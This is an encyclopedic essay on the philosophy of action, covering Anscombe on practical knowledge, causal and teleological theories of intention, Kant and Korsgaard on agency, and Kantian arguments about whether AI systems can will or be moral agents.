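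The man need not have gone through these steps in his head. Anscombe thought it absurd to set out practical reasoning in full as though it described a mental process, and said its point is to describe an order. He also can't have an intention just by announcing it. If he says he is pumping in order to poison the chiefs, but accepts that pumping will not poison them, he does not have that intention.

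This method baffled the book's first reviewers. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces it to Wittgenstein's late notes on psychology, which describe a concept such as sensation through its relations to others, such as duration and place, without reducing it to them. Anscombe describes intention in the same way, through its relations to knowledge, evidence, cause and good. She never says what an intention consists of, as a causal theorist may complain, but she did not set out to.

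### Knowledge without observation

On Anscombe's view, people know what they are intentionally doing, so someone who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question "Why?" She holds that they know this without observation, just as a man usually knows whether his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Teichman traces this idea to Wittgenstein, who described swinging his index finger slightly and being able to say exactly how it moved, though he could hardly feel it. Anscombe calls the man's awareness of his knee knowledge because he might be wrong about it. She did not think that people *know* where they feel pain, since she saw no contrast there between knowing and merely thinking that one knows.

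People can know without looking that they have done something, even if they did not do it intentionally. Someone falling asleep can know in this way that her leg has jerked. But she can't know in the same way what made it jerk, whereas someone startled by a face at the window can know that the face made him jump. Anscombe used this difference to define a class of involuntary movements without assuming that we already understand "voluntary".

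It is more surprising that a man could know without looking that he is filling a cistern. Anscombe thought that people know their own public actions in this way, and not just their plans. She rejected the compromise that the man knows his intention directly but finds out what is happening by observation. One of her test cases is a man who directs a project he cannot see and whose orders may not be carried out. Many philosophers have retreated to the claim that such an agent knows only what he intends or is trying to do. Özaltun (2016), in a study of this passage, argues that Anscombe's original claim is worth keeping and that the agent knows what happens.

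Anscombe uses a shopping list to explain how knowledge of one's own intentional actions differs from ordinary knowledge. A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine. If the detective wrote "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. But the man would be foolish to change "butter" to "margarine" on his own list, because the mistake is in what he did.

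Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, gives a more everyday example. A woman thinks she is drinking her own coffee, and a man tells her it is his. She puts the cup down and picks up her own, rather than just changing her mind about whose coffee she is drinking and carrying on. Campbell takes cases like this to show that practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, does not involve belief. Beliefs have to fit the facts, whereas intentions set a standard for what the agent does. Campbell therefore argues that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief.

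Campbell's view conflicts with the near-universal assumption that knowing something requires believing it. She replaces that assumption with John Hyman's proposal that knowledge is the ability to use a fact as a reason, an ability that might rest on a belief in some cases and on an intention in others. This lets her explain why it is odd to ask the coffee drinker for her evidence that she is drinking coffee. Evidence helps make a judgement fit the facts, but here the action has to fit the judgement. However, intending to do something is not the same as knowing that one is doing it, and an intention can amount to knowledge only if its match with what happens is not luck.

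### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe answered that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas. According to Schwenkler's *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, Aquinas had to explain how God knows created things. Human beings normally get their knowledge from the things they know about, but God cannot depend on anything outside himself. Aquinas concluded that God knows created things by knowing his own ideas of them, and that this knowledge brings them into existence. Schwenkler argues that Anscombe adapted this account to human action.

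Many of Anscombe's followers take "cause" here to mean formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, though Paul (2011) notes in *Deviant Formal Causation* that she never explicitly described her view in those terms. Schwenkler explains the idea with the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. If we leave out her understanding of what she is doing, nothing in her movements determines whether she is making a soufflé or an omelette, or breakfast or lunch, and nothing makes cracking the egg a *means* to the soufflé. Thomas Hobbes held that thought is the inner beginning of voluntary motion, a small movement inside the body that leads to the larger ones outside. On the formal-cause reading, by contrast, Vashti's thought is present for as long as she is cooking and unites her movements into one action.

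Anscombe thought that we do not first find an action and then discover that it makes sense to ask "Why?" She compared actions to written words. Chalk marks on a blackboard would not be a word if marks never had meaning, so we do not first find a word and then discover that it makes sense to ask what it says. A bag of apples, by contrast, would exist even if nobody had ever thought of asking what it weighs.

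The formal-cause reading can make the agent's thought seem to have no effect on what she does. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say "Now I'll go this way… now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them. Even if the leaves had thoughts that arranged their movements into means and ends, they would not be doing anything, because the wind would have taken them to the same places anyway. Schwenkler raises this difficulty and answers it with Aquinas's view that knowledge is practical when it aims at producing something the knower can produce. The agent uses this knowledge to guide what she does. Vashti's understanding that she is making a soufflé, for example, affects what she does with the next egg.

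Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe thought practical knowledge was also an efficient cause, a source of the movement. Campbell says she clearly meant a formal cause, not an efficient one. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the later sections of *Intention*, argues that she meant both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kieran Setiya is sceptical that she meant an efficient cause and Juan Piñeros Glasscock thinks she did. In their own theories, Velleman and Setiya hold that an intention embodies knowledge of one's action and is the efficient cause of that action, which makes them causal theorists.

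Whatever Anscombe meant, the case of the leaves suggests that the agent's thought has to be both. If the thought made no difference to her movements, she would not be acting. Anyone who accepts this cannot claim to explain action without efficient causes. They can still deny that efficient causes are the whole explanation, in which case they disagree with the causal theorist about the reduction claim.

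### Can we divide an action into a movement and its cause?

On the causal theory, an action is a bodily movement with a mental cause of the right kind. Anton Ford, Douglas Lavin and Michael Thompson deny that an action can be divided into a movement and a mental cause. They think an action is not a movement with something added, just as red is not colour with something added.

Thompson starts from the way people explain what they are in the middle of doing. "I'm moving my arm because I'm pumping water" explains one action by a larger one that is still going on. The explanation stops working if we describe the actions as complete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, "I have moved the lever because I have poisoned the inhabitants" sounds as if the speaker had promised to move the lever once they were dead. Thompson thinks explanations that mention wants have the same structure.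 "I'm breaking eggs because I want an omelette" may just mean that the omelette is further off than "because I'm making an omelette" would suggest. It need not cite a mental state that sets the hands moving. Schwenkler credits Lavin with defending the idea that all intentional activity has this structure of means and ends. If Lavin is right, we never reach a bare movement that needs only a mental cause to turn it into an action, however finely we divide what someone does.

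Many actions also include long stretches without any relevant movement. A woman can be writing a letter while she is in the kitchen making a snack. She is still writing it because she represents herself as doing so and will go back to her desk. Someone who makes an omelette decides to make it, checks the fridge, buys milk, and melts the butter. Thompson and others think it is arbitrary to pick one of these points as the one where intending stops and acting begins. This is a good objection to theories that take flipping a switch as their model of action, but less of a problem for Bratman's planning theory. On his theory, the woman's plan persists while she makes her snack and brings her back to the letter afterwards.

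Opponents of dividing an action into a movement, a mental state and a causal link between them also cite deviant causal chains, in which an intention causes the matching behaviour by the wrong route. They argue that if the division were correct, someone should by now have identified the right causal link. Horst (2015), in *Actions and accidents*, argues that the failure to do so is systematic. When we act intentionally, it is no accident that we are doing what we intend, and he thinks the causal theory is ill-suited to explaining why.

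Paul explains the reasoning behind this diagnosis. On the causal theory, what an intention represents is separate from its power to cause behaviour, since a person could represent the same action in a wish that causes nothing. Because the two are separate, they can match by luck, as they do when the climber is so horrified by his own decision to let go that his hands open. Horst himself proposes that intentions are causes, but of a distinctive sort, because an intention could not be the cause it is without representing what it brings about. He therefore denies that we could describe an intention's causal power without mentioning what it represents.

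This diagnosis is plausible, but it does not show that we need a non-causal theory. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, agrees that nobody will specify the right sort of causal history, but he defends Davidson, who still held that reasons are causes. Anscombeans also face the problem of deviance. Suppose the climber thinks "I am letting go" just as fright opens his hands. An Anscombean will say that this thought is not practical knowledge because it does not shape the movement. That seems right, but we still need to know how a thought that shapes a movement differs from one that only sets it off, which the causal theorist could not explain either. Deviance is therefore evidence against the reduction claim, but it does not favour Anscombe over a causal theorist who, like Davidson, had no hope of a reduction.

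### Ten carbon copies

Anscombe's theory also depends on the claim that people know what they are intentionally doing. One argument for this claim is that someone who is doing something intentionally can properly say that she is doing it, and people should assert only what they know.

Davidson replied with a counterexample. A man writes heavily on a page, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor is confident that he is succeeding. But if he is producing ten copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Many philosophers long took this to settle the matter, and recent experimental work appears to support Davidson's verdict.

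Defenders of Anscombe distinguish two versions of the case. In the first, the man can check the copies and write the page out again if only five are legible. They say he knows he *is making* ten copies, just as someone can know she is crossing a street even though a car could still stop her. In the second, he has only one try, perhaps because he is in a copying contest. Then he does not know that he is making ten copies, but it is no longer clear that he makes them intentionally, because so much depends on luck.

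The reply to the first version is open to doubt. *Knowing What I Have Done* defends Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge but argues that knowing what one is doing must include knowing what one has done so far. While the man is writing, he cannot see whether the bottom sheet has taken the ink, so it is doubtful whether he knows what he has done so far.

Schwenkler gives a case that avoids the reply to the second version. A man is filling one of several cisterns to poison the people who drink from it. He knows that some of the cisterns are broken, but not which ones. The one he is filling happens to be sound. He is in full control of his pumping and the water rises because of it, so his success is not the kind of luck that stops an action from being intentional. But he doesn't know that he is filling the cistern, because he would have believed the same at a broken one. He can properly say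 only that he thinks he is filling it. Piñeros Glasscock reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone may stop doing something so gradually that she cannot tell when she stops. Just before that point, she is still doing it intentionally but could too easily be wrong about this to know it. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, also argues that the knowledge requirement is false.

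Few philosophers conclude that knowledge has nothing to do with intentional action. Davidson thought that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description. The copier, for example, may know that he is writing, or that he is making copies. Others require only that she believe she is doing it. Schwenkler draws on Aquinas to explain why a human agent can act intentionally without knowing that she is succeeding. God creates things without using existing materials, so nothing can go wrong between his thought and its object. People have to work with materials that may fail, such as cisterns and carbon paper, so they often need to look to find out whether they are succeeding. This seems the best way to revise Anscombe's view. It keeps the idea that the agent's understanding helps to make her action what it is, but gives up the claim that this understanding is always knowledge.

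### Inference and the two gardeners

Even when people know what they are doing without looking, they may know it by inference. Paul argued in 2009 that a person has special knowledge of her own intentions and knows that she usually carries them out, so she can infer what she is doing. The inference is fast and unconscious, which is why the knowledge seems immediate. This explains the copier's uncertainty well. He knows what he intends, but he also knows that pressing hard on carbon paper does not reliably produce ten copies. Peter Carruthers has suggested, more radically, that we work out what we are doing by the same processes we use to understand other people, except that we have more information about ourselves.

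Critics reply that if an agent knew her own action by inference, she would be a mere observer of it. The coffee drinker seems to support them, because she changes cups when an observer would only change her mind. But Paul can say that the woman does change her mind about which coffee she is drinking, and that she changes cups because she still intends to drink her own. Her belief and intention together explain what Anscombe explained by practical knowledge. The theory's weak point is that it relies on a special knowledge of one's own intentions, which also seems not to come from observation. It therefore moves part of Anscombe's puzzle from actions to intentions without solving it.

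In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul raises a different objection, to the claim that practical knowledge gives an action its form. She compares two gardeners at Anscombe's pump who make the same movements. One wants to kill the people in the house, and the other foresees their deaths but only wants his pay. Each knows, without observing himself, that he is poisoning the inhabitants by refilling the cistern with poisoned water. If this knowledge makes the action what it is, both seem to be doing the same thing, and the deaths become part of what the second gardener intends.

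Anscombe would point out that the gardeners give different answers to "Why?" Paul replies that being ready to give a certain answer cannot determine whether the poisoning was intended, since people often disown what they fully intended. An Anscombean could say instead that the gardeners reasoned differently, and that only one of them treated the poisoning as a means. But the other also knew about the poison when he decided to go ahead, and Paul doubts that the Anscombean can exclude that knowledge from his reasoning without assuming the distinction she is trying to explain. She could accept that people intend everything they foresee, but that would be a strange position for a follower of Anscombe. Anscombe opposed Oxford's honorary degree for President Truman on the ground that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, but she denied that it is always murder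 to attack munitions factories knowing that some innocent people will die.

Campbell's theory suggests a better answer. Someone may know both that she is drinking her coffee and that she is sloshing it out of the cup. On Campbell's view, the first piece of knowledge involves an intention, and the second is an ordinary belief about a side effect. The indifferent gardener's knowledge that he is poisoning people can also be an ordinary belief of this kind. This gives the right verdict, but it uses the difference between intending and believing to identify which knowledge is practical, so practical knowledge cannot also explain what that difference is.

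### Why Mary ate the asparagus

If the two gardeners learned that the water was clean, the murderous one would stop or look for some poison, while the indifferent one would carry on pumping. Teleologists such as George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon can use differences like this to identify what each man is aiming at. They hold that explaining an action by a reason means stating what the action was for. "She went upstairs to fetch her camera" states her goal in going upstairs, and they deny that it is shorthand for a claim that a desire and a belief caused her to go.

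Some philosophers who are not teleologists also deny that reasons are mental states. As Di Nucci notes, they take reasons to be facts, so one can explain an action by a reason without mentioning a mental cause. For example, if Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, her reason is a fact about asparagus.

Teleologists still have to answer Davidson's challenge, which is to say what distinguishes the reason someone acted on from another reason that she merely had. Guido Löhrer and Sehon discuss an example in which Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Suppose two counterfactuals are true of her:

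- If the asparagus had not been healthy, she would not have eaten it.
- If the asparagus had not been delicious, she would still have eaten it.

Together, the counterfactuals indicate that Mary ate the food for her health and not for the taste. On this view, they are true because her behaviour is directed at health, not because of causal relations between her mental states and her movements.

The test needs refinement. Suppose Mary is eating asparagus for her health, but if it had been unhealthy, she would have remembered how good it tastes and eaten it for that reason. The first counterfactual is then false, although health is her actual reason. A teleologist can answer by considering more circumstances. If Mary heard that boiling destroys vitamins, she might steam the asparagus next time, even if steaming made it taste worse. A reserve motive such as taste is unlikely to produce all the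 same adjustments. Causal theorists have similar trouble with backup causes that would have produced the same effect if the actual cause had been absent, so cases like this favour neither side.

But the counterfactuals can hardly be true unless causes make them true. If the asparagus had been unhealthy and nobody had told Mary, she would have eaten it anyway, because her choice depends on what she believes. If someone convinces her that asparagus is unhealthy, she leaves it on the plate, but if someone changes her mind only about the taste, she still eats it. On a common view of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On that view, Mary's belief is one of the causes of her eating, so the teleologist has made a causal claim in other words.

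A teleologist may reply that one thing can depend on another without being its effect. If a man had not died, his wife would not have become a widow, but her becoming a widow just consists in his dying while they are married. No further process connects the two. But Mary's eating does not consist in her having a belief about health, so it cannot depend on her belief in this way.

Suppose another diner, Martha, eats the same meal in the same way, but because she likes the taste. When someone tells them both that asparagus is unhealthy, Mary puts down her fork and Martha goes on eating. If the two women had been physically identical and had heard the same words in the same surroundings, it would be a mystery why their bodies then moved differently. They must have differed in some way beforehand, and that difference must have helped to produce what they did next.

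Teleologists can accept this and still deny that "Mary ate it for her health" reports a cause. Her friends can know her goal without knowing anything about the mechanism that kept her behaviour directed at it, and various mechanisms could have done so. This is a reasonable challenge to the causal explanation claim, the claim that to explain an action by a reason is to cite one of its causes, but it is a weaker challenge to the reduction claim. If causes produce the whole pattern of adjustments that reveals Mary's goal, a defender of the reduction can say that having the goal is just having causes that produce such a pattern.

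### What these accounts require of an agent

Teleological accounts suggest that an agent has an intention only if its behaviour varies with the circumstances, or with its information about them, in ways that serve one goal and not another. An observer can test what an agent is aiming at by changing which actions would serve each candidate goal and seeing what the agent does. This condition is too easy to meet on its own. A heat-seeking missile changes course when its target does, but few people would say that it intends to hit the target. A teleologist who agrees has to explain why the missile's behaviour does not reveal an intention of its own.

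Anscombe's account is more demanding. The agent's actions must have an order, so that it does one thing *by* doing another and for the sake of a third. The agent must also have some grasp of that order that does not come from watching itself. Her critics have shown that this grasp need not always be knowledge, and the talking leaves show that it must guide the agent's behaviour. This grasp must also set the standard for that behaviour, so that when the agent finds it is not doing what it took itself to be doing, it changes what it does.

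An agent can have intentions without being able to explain them in words. Anscombe allowed that we can speak of a cat's intention in stalking a bird, though the cat can't tell us about it. Good explanations would also not be enough to show intention. A machine might read a record of its own outputs and give a sensible reason for each one, but it would still only be like the detective, who can say what the man bought because he followed him round the shops. To be like the man with the shopping list, the machine would have to correct its actions when they didn't match what it set out to do, as the man would go back for butter if he noticed he had picked up margarine.

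## The Kantian view: agency as seen by the one who acts

A shopper who goes back for the butter is holding his conduct to a standard he accepts. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought that this ability sets agents apart from everything else in nature. His followers add that we can make sense of it only from the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone deciding what to do rather than predicting what will happen. Kant accepted the causal origin claim, since he held that every human action, considered as an event, follows from natural causes. But he denied that we can understand everything about an action from its causes.

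### Acting on a principle

Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act "in accordance with the representation of laws". A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having any idea of it, whereas a woman who returns a book because she thinks people should return what they borrow acts on her idea of a principle. Kant called this capacity the will, and he identified it with practical reason because it takes reasoning to get from a principle to an action.

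Kant distinguishes willing an end from merely wishing for it. Someone who wills an end, he says, summons all the means in her power, and insofar as reason governs her, she also wills the indispensable means. By this standard, the woman who wants clean teeth but never calls a dentist only wishes for them. Kant thinks the link between willing an end and willing the means follows from what willing is, since to will an end is already to think of oneself as bringing it about. A draughtsman has to learn from geometry that he can bisect a line by drawing two arcs from its ends. But if he knows that nothing else will work, and he fully wills the result, he also wills the arcs.

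The end need not be a good one. Kant remarks that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as far as skill goes. In another example, a shopkeeper does what duty requires by charging inexperienced customers the same as everyone else, but he does it only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He still acts on a principle, which Kant calls his *maxim*.

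### One act in two orders

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant set out several *antinomies*, pairs of apparently sound arguments for opposite conclusions. The Third Antinomy is about freedom. The first argument is that some cause must be able to start a series of events by itself. If natural causes were the only ones, whatever happens would depend on an earlier state, which itself came about and so depends on a still earlier one. The series would never reach a beginning, so it would never completely explain anything. The second argument is that no cause can start a series by itself. If one did, as when someone freely gets up from a chair, nothing in the state of the world just before would explain why the series started. That would break the rule that every event follows from an earlier one according to a law, which Kant thought we need to tell experience from dreams.

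Kant's solution relies on his distinction between things as they appear to us in space and time and things as they are in themselves. Every event we can observe has an earlier event as its cause. But something that is not an event in time may underlie what we observe, and it may be free. The same act can then have a full set of natural causes and also express a decision of reason that no earlier event produced. Kant's example is a malicious lie. We may trace it to the liar's upbringing, bad company and shameless temperament, and believe that these determined it. We still blame him, because we think his reason could and should have governed what he did. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant added that with enough insight into a person's mind and circumstances we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, and still call him free.

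Kant argues in the *Groundwork* that we have no acquaintance with the will as it is in itself, so we must regard our actions as "caused by other appearances, namely, desires and preferences" (*Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals*, Jonathan Bennett's modernised version, 2005). Kant sounds much like Davidson here. He adds that the same person, as a reasoning being, must also think of herself as subject to laws of reason. She learns from these laws what she ought to do, which she could not learn from a history of her desires.

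In Kant's theory, unlike Chisholm's, every brain event is caused by an earlier event. But Kant claims only that freedom is consistent with natural causes, and he admits that we cannot understand how actions arise from a cause outside time. This part of his theory therefore cannot explain why someone did one thing and not another.

### Deciding under the idea of freedom

Kant also gives an argument that does not depend on knowledge of things in themselves. He writes that any being that "cannot act otherwise than under the idea of freedom" is free in a practical respect, meaning that any laws that would bind a free being also bind it. He then argues that every rational being with a will must act under this idea. He thinks that reason must regard itself as the author of its own judgements. Suppose an engineer judges that a bridge is safe, then learns that a drug made him think so regardless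 of the evidence. He can no longer regard the thought as his judgement about the bridge, and has to treat it as an effect of the drug. Kant thinks the same is true when reason decides what to do: it must regard itself as the author of its decisions.

Christine Korsgaard, the best-known contemporary defender of a Kantian theory of agency, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you know that a device in your brain will control everything you do today. You still have to decide whether to get up, and you have to choose as if you were free. Knowing about the device doesn't help, because it gives you no reason either to get up or to stay in bed.

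This argument proves less than it may seem to. Someone who is deciding must believe that her thinking will affect what she does, and she can't take the outcome for granted. But she can also believe that earlier causes will determine how her thinking goes. Kant partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says he argues this way so that he need not prove freedom theoretically. The argument is more convincing about reasons. Ruth, at her meeting, can't decide how to vote by finding out what her brain is about to do. She needs to know what reasons there are to support the motion, and she can't learn that from a list of causes.

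### Korsgaard on impulses and principles

Korsgaard builds her theory on this difference. In a passage that Mosti quotes in *'From Now On, I Choose How to Act'*, she writes that reflection "confers on us a kind of authority over ourselves". An animal that wants food goes after it, but a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether to act on the desire. Once she has asked, the strength of the desire no longer settles what she will do. She needs a reason, and therefore a principle for deciding which desires give her reasons.

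In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that an action has to come from the agent as a whole, as a person's vote does and a facial tic, which comes from something in her, does not. She thinks nobody is automatically unified in this way, and gives the example of Jeremy, a student who sits down to prepare for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He passes a bookshop and goes in after a book that catches his eye, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise of the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking anything, in too much pain to study. Each step makes sense to him when he takes it, but he completes almost none of what he sets out to do.

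Korsgaard concludes that to choose as one person, someone has to choose on principles that apply beyond the case in front of them, even if they later revise those principles. If Jeremy's choices committed him to nothing beyond the impulse of the moment, nothing would distinguish him from the series of his impulses. By choosing on principle, he makes himself into an agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. This is her answer to the complaint that the agent disappears from the causal theory. She thinks a person exists as an agent only by choosing on principle among the desires and beliefs that produce an action, so she does not look for the agent among those desires and beliefs.

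An apparent problem is that Jeremy would have to exist before he could create himself by acting. Korsgaard replies that living things also create themselves through their own activity. A giraffe stays alive by eating leaves and turning them into its own body, and it does not exist before this activity begins. The comparison makes it easier to see how an agent could maintain her unity by acting, but it does little to explain how she first acquired it.

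### Can anyone act badly?

Korsgaard thinks the principles that unify an agent include Kant's *categorical imperative*, the requirement to act only on maxims that one could at the same time will as universal laws. But if following this principle is part of what makes behaviour an action, it seems that nobody can act badly. A murder would be something that merely happened in the murderer. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar difficulty for Kant in 1888. If people are free only when they do what reason requires, a villain is not free and we have no right to blame him. Kant invited the objection by writing that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". He can reply that a will may be under laws without obeying them, which is how he describes the human will. The objection is harder for Korsgaard to answer, because she holds that these laws make an action what it is.

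Korsgaard replies that a thing can meet the standards for its kind to a greater or lesser degree. A house with a leaking roof shelters people badly, but it is still a house. Similarly, a bad action is a defective action that does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. She takes her examples from Plato's *Republic*, whose bad characters organise their lives around poor principles such as the love of honour or money. A miser acts, and his avarice gives his life some order. But in some circumstances it would fail to keep him unified, and Korsgaard thinks this would not happen to a just person.

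This describes someone like Jeremy well, and perhaps the miser. It is less convincing about a careful criminal who plans for years, resists every temptation to spend the money early, and keeps his word to his accomplices. He seems more unified than many decent people. Even if his unity depends on favourable circumstances, his crimes do not seem less intentional than other people's good deeds. It is more plausible that a lasting intention requires some principle that holds a person's choices together, but not necessarily a moral one.

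### Velleman's constitutive aim

David Velleman agrees with Korsgaard that action has a standard built into it, but he explains the standard by a motive. He compares action with belief. A thought counts as a belief rather than a fantasy partly because the believer's mind regulates it for truth. He thinks behaviour counts as action because a particular motive regulates it, which he calls the *constitutive aim* of action. In the 1992 paper about the man who quarrelled with his friend, the motive was a desire to act in accordance with reasons. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) and much of his later work, it is a desire to understand what one is doing. Suppose you are walking up Fifth Avenue and realise that you have forgotten why. You stop, even though you can see where you are. Velleman takes this as a sign that you want to understand what you are doing, and that this desire was helping to control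 your walking before you noticed anything wrong.

Velleman thinks that this motive can play the part of the agent because people cannot step back from it as they can from anger or hunger. Someone who asks what reason she has to keep caring about reasons already shows that she cares about them. A Kantian may object that a desire does not gain authority by being inescapable, since a compulsion can be inescapable too. But Velleman's motive works by making a person responsive to reasons, whereas a compulsive urge to check the locks works in spite of them. It is doubtful whether this difference is enough to explain why she *ought* to follow the reasons.

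Velleman's proposal has a clear advantage as a theory of intention, because it easily accounts for bad action. A thief who understands exactly what he is doing, and why, can satisfy the constitutive aim as well as anyone. From Korsgaard's point of view, the drawback is that, on his account, very little morality follows from being an agent.

If Velleman is right, stepping back from an impulse and choosing on principle could consist of psychological causes, as the causal reduction claim requires. But he has not solved the problem of deviant causal chains. A lecturer might mean to stop talking, and her wish to understand what she is doing might make her so self-conscious that her voice fails. She would not have fallen silent on purpose, just as the nervous climber did not let go on purpose.

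### Is the practical standpoint only a way of looking?

A sceptic can accept everything Kantians say about the practical standpoint and still doubt that people are free. People may have to regard themselves as free when they decide, but they could be mistaken, just as a ship on the horizon can look motionless from the harbour while it is moving. This objection succeeds against a Kantian who wants to prove that people are free. Kant says more about the metaphysics of freedom, but his claims concern things in themselves, which he thinks nobody can know.

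The charge is weaker when applied to intention. Ruth's view of what she is doing changes what she does, whereas watching a ship does not change its course. Because she takes herself to be voting, she waits for the chair to call for votes, keeps her arm up until he has counted it, and objects if he leaves her out. An account of her action therefore has to include her standpoint.

A causal theorist can include it, as a state of Ruth that represents what she is doing and guides her arm. But such a state does not answer Ruth's own question, which was whether the motion deserves her vote. Facts about what Ruth treats as a reason do not settle whether it is a good one. Kantians therefore have a strong case that a causal account of a decision cannot replace the thinking that goes into it. That does not refute the reduction claim, because people form intentions for terrible reasons as well as good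 ones. To refute it, a Kantian would have to show that even *treating* something as a reason involves more than causes, which is close to the doubt about explaining good reasoning that Davidson left unresolved.

### Why Kantians deny that machines are moral agents

Kant defined the will as a kind of causality that belongs to living beings insofar as they are rational. This might seem to exclude machines, but he also insisted that moral laws hold for every rational being, not just humans, and his arguments rely on reason much more than on life. Most Kantians who have written about AI still conclude that machines are not moral agents, though they start from different premises.

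The most common premise is that a machine cannot give laws to itself. In *Kant Machine* (2026), the philosopher Yuk Hui sets a "Kant test" beside Alan Turing's imitation game. As Roome (2026) explains in *Book Review*, a machine would pass the Kant test by governing itself morally, and talking like a moral person would not be enough. Hui thinks no machine can pass. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he holds that a machine always follows rules imposed by someone else, so by definition it cannot be morally autonomous.

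Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, criticises Hui for treating clockwork, feedback devices and neural networks as stages of a single development, but agrees with him about autonomy. Lee cites Kant's argument that a being moved by its own thoughts would be no freer than a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once wound up, if earlier causes fixed those thoughts. Lee places language models in this position because training adjusts their parameters to an objective that they cannot authorise. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker make a similar argument in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Kim and Schönecker. They assume that engineers can build a robot with the full range of human intelligence. They argue that whether engineers program the moral law into the robot or it learns the law from experience, the law still comes from what Kant called "an alien hand", and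 the robot cannot make it binding on itself.

The trouble with this premise is that people's principles also come from somewhere, including their parents, schools and genes. Kant himself says that natural causes determine everything people do, as far as anyone can observe. He avoids concluding that people are no freer than a turnspit by saying that they may also be free as they are in themselves. But no one can observe this freedom in a person, any more than in a machine. Schönecker argues briefly that computers cannot be free because they obey the laws of physics, but human bodies obey them too, so he needs a further reason to treat computers differently. The most promising one in Kant is that people have to regard themselves as free when they deliberate. Whether a machine also has to do this depends on how it works, and we can't settle it just by knowing that someone built the machine.

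Schönecker's main argument is that computers cannot recognise the moral law as binding because they have no feelings. Human beings don't automatically do what morality requires, so they experience the moral law as a command. On his reading of Kant, they recognise that the command binds them through a feeling of respect, not by deducing it from anything else. To show that computers have no feelings, Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like. Schönecker concludes that being in a computational state is not the same as having a feeling. But the physical facts Mary knew also left out what people experience when they see red, and people do have that experience. So the absence of feelings from a physical description of a computer does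 not show that the computer has none. Schönecker allows that a computer might conceivably have feelings, since minds seem to have evolved from matter. He thinks it very unlikely, because a computer is so much simpler than a brain, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine.

Hui also relies on Kant's distinction between applying a rule one already has and *reflective* judgement, which starts with a particular case and looks for a rule that fits it. According to Roome, Hui thinks that moral action needs reflective judgement, and that calculation cannot fully capture it. Schönecker considers a related argument but declines to defend it. Kant pointed out that if applying every rule required a further rule, we could never apply any. This might suggest that a computer, which has only rules, could not judge, but Schönecker asks what a person's judgement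 rests on if it neither follows a rule nor is a matter of chance. It may well come from a rapid, unconscious weighing of considerations, which could itself follow rules.

In *Can AI Will?*, Jo draws a parallel with Kant's theory of knowledge, which holds that a thinker must be able to attach "I think" to each of her thoughts. Jo argues that a moral agent must likewise be able to attach "I will" to what she wants, unifying her conflicting desires under her own principles. On this view, however intelligent a machine becomes, it is not a moral agent until it forms desires independently and ascribes them to itself. This condition is more useful than freedom in itself, because a machine might turn out to meet it or not. A machine would not meet it just by producing the words "I want", because it must have a desire to ascribe to itself.

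### Moral agency and intention

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) denies that machines are moral agents but still thinks that they act. In Sanwoolu's view, AI systems lack the free will and autonomy that Kant required, but they can be agents of a lesser kind, and developers can still train them to test their maxims by the categorical imperative. Similarly, a child can tell the truth because her parents insist on it, long before she understands why honesty matters.

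Others go further. In *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, Bojanowski grants that AI systems can reason and solve problems, but compares them to Pavlov's dog, conditioned to produce what people regard as right without understanding the reasons. He puts their "actions" in quotation marks. Benossi and Bernecker find it implausible that robots act on a representation of rules, and think they follow their rules blindly. If they are right, robots are more like the stone than the shopkeeper, because they have no will in Kant's sense.

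A difficulty in his own argument leads Schönecker to a similar claim. Kant believed that a perfectly good being, such as God, would have a will without needing the feeling of respect, since nothing in it would resist the moral law. A computer's lack of moral feelings is therefore not enough to show that it has no will. Schönecker answers that acts of will are about something and computational states are not, so computers do not will anything. This argument would rule out beliefs in computers as well as intentions. But it rests on a claim about intentionality, which he admits is highly disputed, and that claim does not come from Kant's theory of morality.

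Kant himself left room for intention without moral agency. As Benossi and Bernecker note, he distinguished *humanity*, the capacity to set oneself ends of any kind, from *personality*, the capacity to give oneself moral laws and obey them. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he remarked that a being might reason superbly about its ends and the means to them without ever suspecting that a moral law existed. Such a being could not be a moral agent, but like the poisoner, it could decide on a death and take the steps needed to bring it about.

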